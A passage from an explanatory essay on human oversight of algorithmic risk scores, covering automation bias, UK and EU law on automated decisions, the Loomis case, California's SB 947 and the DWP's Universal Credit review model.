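| Have experts review a sample of agreements and overrides without seeing the score | Whether staff missed evidence in the file | Experts may share the same blind spots |
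| Count overrides of high and low scores separately | Whether staff override mainly in one direction | The count cannot show which overrides were right |

Hiding the score in some cases gives the clearest evidence of the tool's effect. The county does not know beforehand whether the score helps the families concerned, so hiding it is not clearly unfair to them. If the score proves clearly helpful, the county should stop hiding it.

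### When the target variable is wrong

These safeguards cannot repair a model that predicts the wrong thing. Suppose 100 callers each report that a child is going hungry, and only two of the children would enter foster care if nobody visited. A model trained to predict foster care will correctly give these families very low scores. An accurate explanation of why the scores are low, or a prompt to reconsider the evidence, would not make the scores measure hunger.

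Some safeguards would make matters worse. If the county uses foster placement to measure harm, the triage rule will recommend, with high confidence, against visiting any of the 100 families. If a supervisor visits them all anyway, the monitoring records will count 98 of the visits as needless, and managers may tell the supervisor to trust the tool more. A model trained to decide when to defer will learn not to pass such cases to supervisors, because their decisions on them will look poor in the data.

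It would help a little if the supervisor recorded a judgement before seeing the score and the screen named the outcome the score predicts. The supervisor could then see that this outcome is narrower than the decision at hand, and send someone because the child is hungry. But neither step would show which of the hungry children most needs a visit. To choose among them, the county would have to start recording hunger, or take these calls out of the ranking and decide them another way.

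## What the law asks of the human decision-maker

A supervisor who sends a caseworker to a hungry child despite a score of 2 per cent overrides the tool. If an English council ran the hotline, the law would require its supervisor to be willing to do this, because English courts have long held that an official who is given a discretion by statute must actually exercise it. Newer laws on data protection and AI add further duties, many of which depend on how much a person contributes to the decision.

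### The duty to exercise a discretion

Officials break the older rule if they fetter their discretion by applying a policy so rigidly that no individual case could change the result. The leading case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, which the House of Lords decided in 1970. The ministry could give grants for new equipment but refused them for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. It lost because the judges held that a ministry with many similar applications may adopt a firm policy if it is still willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

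A council could therefore tell its supervisor to visit families who score above 25 per cent and normally not to visit the rest. The supervisor could lawfully follow this policy on 95 calls out of 100, but would break the law by not reading the call notes whenever the score was low, because nothing a caller said could then change the decision.

Officials also act unlawfully if they let someone else make a decision that a statute gave to them. Ministers may act through their own civil servants, but they generally need Parliament's permission to hand a decision to anyone else. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing*, also from 1970, the housing minister refused permission to dig for gravel on good farmland because the policy was to refuse unless the agriculture minister had no objection. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect decided the case. A council that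 visited families only when a supplier's software recommended it could be challenged on the same ground.

Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, apply both rules to algorithms. They associate fettering with tools that an agency builds itself and improper delegation with tools from outside developers. They conclude that uncritical reliance on a tool "probably" breaks these rules. There is little case law on this. They looked at policing, immigration, welfare and healthcare in six other countries and found that automation bias had not become a major legal concern in any of them, though they expected more lawsuits.

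The delegation rule may matter most when the cut-off for a visit is set, before any family gets a score. A supplier who sets the cut-off has decided how bad it is to miss a child at risk compared with making a needless visit. If a statute left that judgement to the council, the council should make it, even if its supervisor then considers every call carefully.

Over-relying on a score and breaking these rules are separate failings. A supervisor might read that a violent ex-partner has moved back in, underestimate how much this raises the risk, and follow a low score. The supervisor has relied on the score too much but has probably acted lawfully, because courts ask whether officials considered the case and seldom whether they weighed it well. Another supervisor might follow the score without opening the notes, on a call where the notes contain nothing new. That decision is probably unlawful,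 even though reading the notes would not have made it more accurate.

It is also hard to prove that an official had a closed mind. A parent who challenged the decision would see a refusal and perhaps a sentence of reasons, which could have come from a careful supervisor or a careless one. Training materials, time limits and records of overrides would be better evidence. In Poland, where clerks changed fewer than one profile in 100, a court might have inferred that most clerks were not considering cases individually.

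One item on Zerilli and colleagues' checklist for agencies partly conflicts with these rules. They recommend that when software is better at part of a task, the agency should effectively bar staff from interfering with its output. An agency can do this for the calculation of a score, but not for the decision to visit if a statute gives that decision to a person.

### When a score is already a decision

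Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national law authorises, but they come with safeguards, typically including a right to have a person look at the case and a right to contest the result.

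An agency might try to get around the word "solely" by having an official approve whatever the computer produced. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision.

The court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

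This last reason is weaker when an agency runs its own model, because the same body then has the score and makes the decision. But two weeks later, Austria's highest administrative court applied the same test to the employment service's own tool when it sent that case back to the lower court. The test was how far the advisers' decisions would depend on the computer's grouping, and the service's assurance that advisers had the final say did not settle this.

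Under this test, research on reliance becomes legal evidence, because a score is more likely to count as the decision the more closely staff follow it. The court did not set a percentage, and how often staff agree with the score would be a poor guide, because they might have made most of the same decisions without it. An agency that hid the score in a random sample of cases would have better evidence of how strongly its staff drew on the score.

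Article 22 does not cover police and criminal courts, for which the EU has a separate directive with a similar rule.

A second judgment, from February 2025 (C-203/22), concerns explanations. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because the customer had failed an automated credit check. The court held that people in this position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach their result. Handing over a complex formula is not enough, because few people could understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

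At a European hotline, a parent might learn from such an explanation that the score would have been 9 per cent instead of 20 without four reports from 2019. A parent who knew that two of those reports were about a neighbour's children could then get the record corrected. In Allegheny County, families may not learn their scores. The European right to an explanation applies only if the score counts as an automated decision. If the hotline supervisor gave the score moderate weight, the family could not use this judgment to demand an explanation, although a wrong record might still have changed the decision.

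### Naming automation bias in a statute

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses over-reliance directly. It imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, which include tools for assessing eligibility for public benefits and some tools for policing and the courts. The list of high-risk uses does not specifically mention screening reports of child abuse.

Under Article 14, developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or override it. Developers must also enable those people to remain aware of automation bias, the article's term for a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

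Article 14's aim of making overseers aware of automation bias is modest. Physicians trained in AI literacy still followed a language model's wrong advice in one trial, and radiologists who knew what information an AI had used still counted that evidence twice. Article 14 also does not require anyone to measure whether overseers catch errors, and a developer might argue that a warning in the manual satisfies the requirement on automation bias. The duty to give overseers authority and support could do more good, because it affects whether they have the time and standing to disagree.

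None of this applies yet. A new regulation has postponed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The content of the oversight duties has not changed. The whole Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

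The delay has not satisfied those who wanted a lighter law. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in a commentary, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the Act still requires too much of high-risk systems. Until December 2027, the duties of a European benefits office that uses risk scores come mainly from the GDPR and national administrative law.

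### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. A decision is now based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If a clerk approves a list without reading it, the decisions are therefore still solely automated. The Act does not define how much involvement is meaningful. It requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and it lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

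The Act also changed the consequences of failing the test. It allows most significant automated decisions, as long as the organisation tells people about them and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. An agency may now find it easier to admit that a process is automated and provide these safeguards than to pay for careful human review of every case. That could be better for the people affected than a pretence of review, provided that whoever hears their challenge has time to consider it.

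The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data regulator, gives more practical advice in *Human review*. It recommends that organisations train reviewers, give them a manageable caseload, and make sure that they are independent and can influence senior managers. A manageable caseload is probably the hardest of these to provide, since reading the notes on every call would take most of the hotline supervisor's week. If an agency allowed half that time, it could hardly claim that the supervisor's involvement was meaningful for every call.

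The rule against fettering discretion applies alongside the data protection rules. An agency that complies fully with the 2025 Act might still act unlawfully if the statute that gave it the power requires an official to use judgement and the official does not.

### A warning in Wisconsin, corroboration in California

The best-known American ruling on risk scores is *State v. Loomis*, from 2016. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after prosecutors linked him to a drive-by shooting. A commercial tool called COMPAS rated him at high risk of reoffending, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because the company kept its method secret. He also argued that the use of a score based on group data denied him an individualized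 sentence.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider the scores but not to use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. It also ordered that reports containing the scores warn judges in writing, among other things, that the method is secret, that some studies have raised questions about whether the tool rates minority offenders as riskier than they are, and that its developers did not design it for sentencing.

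Warnings about a tool's low accuracy may help a little. Zerilli and colleagues mention emerging evidence from simulated trials that they can counteract some of judges' automation bias. The requirement to give independent reasons is harder to enforce. The trial judge said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, but no higher court could check this, because nobody can observe the sentence the judge would have given without seeing the score. Judges can nearly always find another reason for a sentence in a serious case, and they may sincerely believe that this reason was decisive. Similarly, Green and Chen's participants did not seem to notice that scores had changed their priorities.

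California has since written a more specific rule for workplaces, Senate Bill 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 after vetoing an earlier version in October 2025. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the law bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. An employer who relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision with other relevant information. Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), which relays reporting by CNBC, lists managers' evaluations, peer reviews and personnel files as examples of such information. The employer must also give the worker written notice that it primarily used AI, a description of the data about the worker, and the name of a person who can explain the decision.

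The law governs employers, so it would not control how a county treats families reported to its hotline. But it specifies what the reviewer must do, which most oversight rules leave vague. This sensible instruction can still go wrong. Suppose a system recommends dismissing a warehouse worker because of two poor evaluations, and the reviewer finds the same two evaluations in the personnel file and treats them as corroboration. The employer has now counted the same evidence twice and may be more confident than before. The requirement would work better if reviewers had to use information that the system lacked. It also requires them to look for support for the decision, but they would be more likely to find a mistake if they looked for reasons against it.

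The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who ran the experiments on bail and loans with Chen, thinks most rules of this kind rest on a mistake. He examined 41 policies from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some prohibit solely automated decisions, some require that staff be free to override the tool, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful".

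The first step of the argument is that people cannot do what these policies require. In experiments, people have followed bad advice, rejected good advice and changed their priorities without noticing, and explanations have done little to help. The second step is that the policies therefore do harm by making flawed tools seem acceptable. An agency can admit that its model is sometimes wrong or biased, but answer that a person always makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the supplier can blame the agency for misusing the tool, and the agency can blame the caseworker for failing to override it.

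*Loomis* is a good example of the second step. The court acknowledged serious doubts about COMPAS but let judges keep using it, largely because they would know about those doubts and could disregard the score. If judges cannot reliably do that, the warnings did more to keep COMPAS in use than to protect defendants.

Oversight sometimes works, so the first step is too sweeping if it means that it never does. When Allegheny County's software displayed wrong scores, staff found many of the families whose risk it had understated. In the Colorado trial, teams who had the score seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. Both groups had information that the model lacked and managers who let them use it. Not all decision-makers have these, and the oversight rules above do little to guarantee them. The evidence supports a narrower version of Green's claim, that a legal right to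 override a tool is almost no evidence that people will override it in the right cases.

Another reply is that human involvement has purposes besides catching a model's errors. A parent who rings the council to explain that the old reports were about someone else needs to reach a person who can listen and change the decision. That person may be poor at judging whether a 20 per cent forecast is too high, but can correct a mistaken identity. The rule against fettering protects this chance to be heard, which would be worth having even if officials did not make forecasts more accurate. But this does not show that a human reviewer makes a bad model safe.

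Accountability might also make people better overseers. Zerilli and colleagues found that incentives, including making decision-makers answer for their decisions, seem to counteract some automation bias. But if managers question only those who depart from the tool, accountability will make staff defer to it more.

Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and produce evidence that its staff can oversee it as the agency intends. The public or its elected representatives would then review the case and could reject it. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues want developers to bear a similar burden, but Green also requires evidence about the staff. A county would have to show more than the model's AUC, for example that supervisors who see the score find more of the children in danger than supervisors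 who do not.

This is a better test than asking whether an official has the power to say no, but it is demanding. The Colorado trial covered 4,681 children and still left much uncertainty about how far the score reduced injuries. A small county could never run a trial that large, and evidence from elsewhere might not apply. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, sorted defendants well in New Mexico but poorly in Dane County. Agencies also cannot test how staff use a tool without letting some of them use it, so the law would have to allow limited pilots. A county that failed the test would go back to unaided judgement, which it had never been required to test.

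The last point is a reason to hold old and new methods to the same standard where possible, not to exempt the new ones. A county can choose whether to introduce a model, and it loses least if it finds out during a pilot that staff cannot use the model well. For smaller agencies, a state government could pool the results of several pilots. The standard could also vary with the stakes, so that a tool used in decisions to remove children from home would need much stronger evidence than one for sending reminders.

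### Choosing benefit claims to review

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model in a setting that raises many of these questions. Universal Credit is the country's main benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes, and the department checks some claims through Targeted Case Reviews. A review may find that a claimant is getting too much or too little, or that there is fraud, according to the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*. Millions of claimants will be reviewed in the coming years, according to *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026).

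IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that the DWP was testing an AI model to identify Universal Credit claims for review. The department says the model only helps to select cases and staff will make all the decisions.

Two parliamentary answers show how much depends on the wording. In Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024), an MP asked in December 2024 whether the department used algorithmic risk scores to choose claimants for a review, and the minister replied that it did not. In October 2026 another MP, Ben Spencer, asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals proved justified, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department does not use such models "to refer claims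 directly for fraud investigation". It gave none of the figures he requested.

That answer is consistent with the test. A Targeted Case Review checks whether a claim is correct, and the minister listed these reviews separately from the work of fraud investigators. A model could therefore choose a claim for review, and a member of staff who found something suspicious could refer it for investigation. The model would not have referred anyone directly, but without it the claimant might never have come under suspicion.

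Staff decide whether a selected claim is correct and what to do if it is not. This mostly involves finding facts, such as how much a claimant has in savings, and applying rules, so in Bingham's terms it calls for judgement more than discretion. The department has much more discretion over whom to review, since it could prioritise large errors, likely fraud or people it may be underpaying. The model influences this choice. A promise that staff will decide the outcome of each review does not show that anyone considers whether each selection was sensible.

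Being selected for review is itself a burden on claimants. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, reports that they have to produce documents with minimal explanation of why. The department can suspend payments to people who do not supply what it asks for. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that the department found errors in 20 per cent of the claims it reviewed in 2024–25, against an expected 24 per cent. Four in five reviews therefore burdened someone whose claim was correct. A model that raised the figure to 30 per cent would find 100 more errors in every 1,000 reviews and subject 100 fewer people with correct claims to a review.

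Such a gain could still be unfair if the wrongly selected people came mainly from certain groups. Big Brother Watch reports that the department's own analyses found disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness in another model, which flags requests for advance payments, and in several pilot tools. Reviewers cannot correct such a disparity by deciding each case well, because they never see the people the model did not select.

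The law gives claimants only partial protection. A 1998 statute lets a computer make many benefit decisions on the secretary of state's behalf, so the rule against delegation is weaker here than for the council's hotline. Under the 2025 Act, claimants would first have to show that being selected for a review is a significant decision. Suspending a payment clearly is one, but a member of staff is probably involved by then.

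The department's promises give claimants little to test. In the thread *‘There will always be a human intervention’*, advisers on the welfare-rights forum rightsnet discuss two of the department's data protection assessments for the reviews. In one, the department had blacked out a whole section. In the other, the same section contained only the assurance quoted in the thread's title, which does not tell a claimant what the person checks or whether they know why the computer picked the claim.

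An earlier DWP system shows that the department can do better. The legal campaign group Foxglove spent three years investigating an algorithm that gave benefit claimants a risk score, because it suspected that the algorithm unfairly targeted disabled people. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports that caseworkers did not see the scores and received a random mix of high-scoring and low-scoring cases. They therefore could not defer to the score, or infer from being sent a claim that it had scored highly. Foxglove concluded that, as far as it could tell, the algorithm did not influence the results. It dropped the case, but objected that the department should have published these facts before introducing the system.

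The same arrangement would suit the new test and let the department answer Spencer's question with figures. If reviewers received some randomly chosen claims mixed in with those the model selected, without knowing which were which, the department could learn whether the model finds more errors than random selection and whether it does so equally well for different groups.
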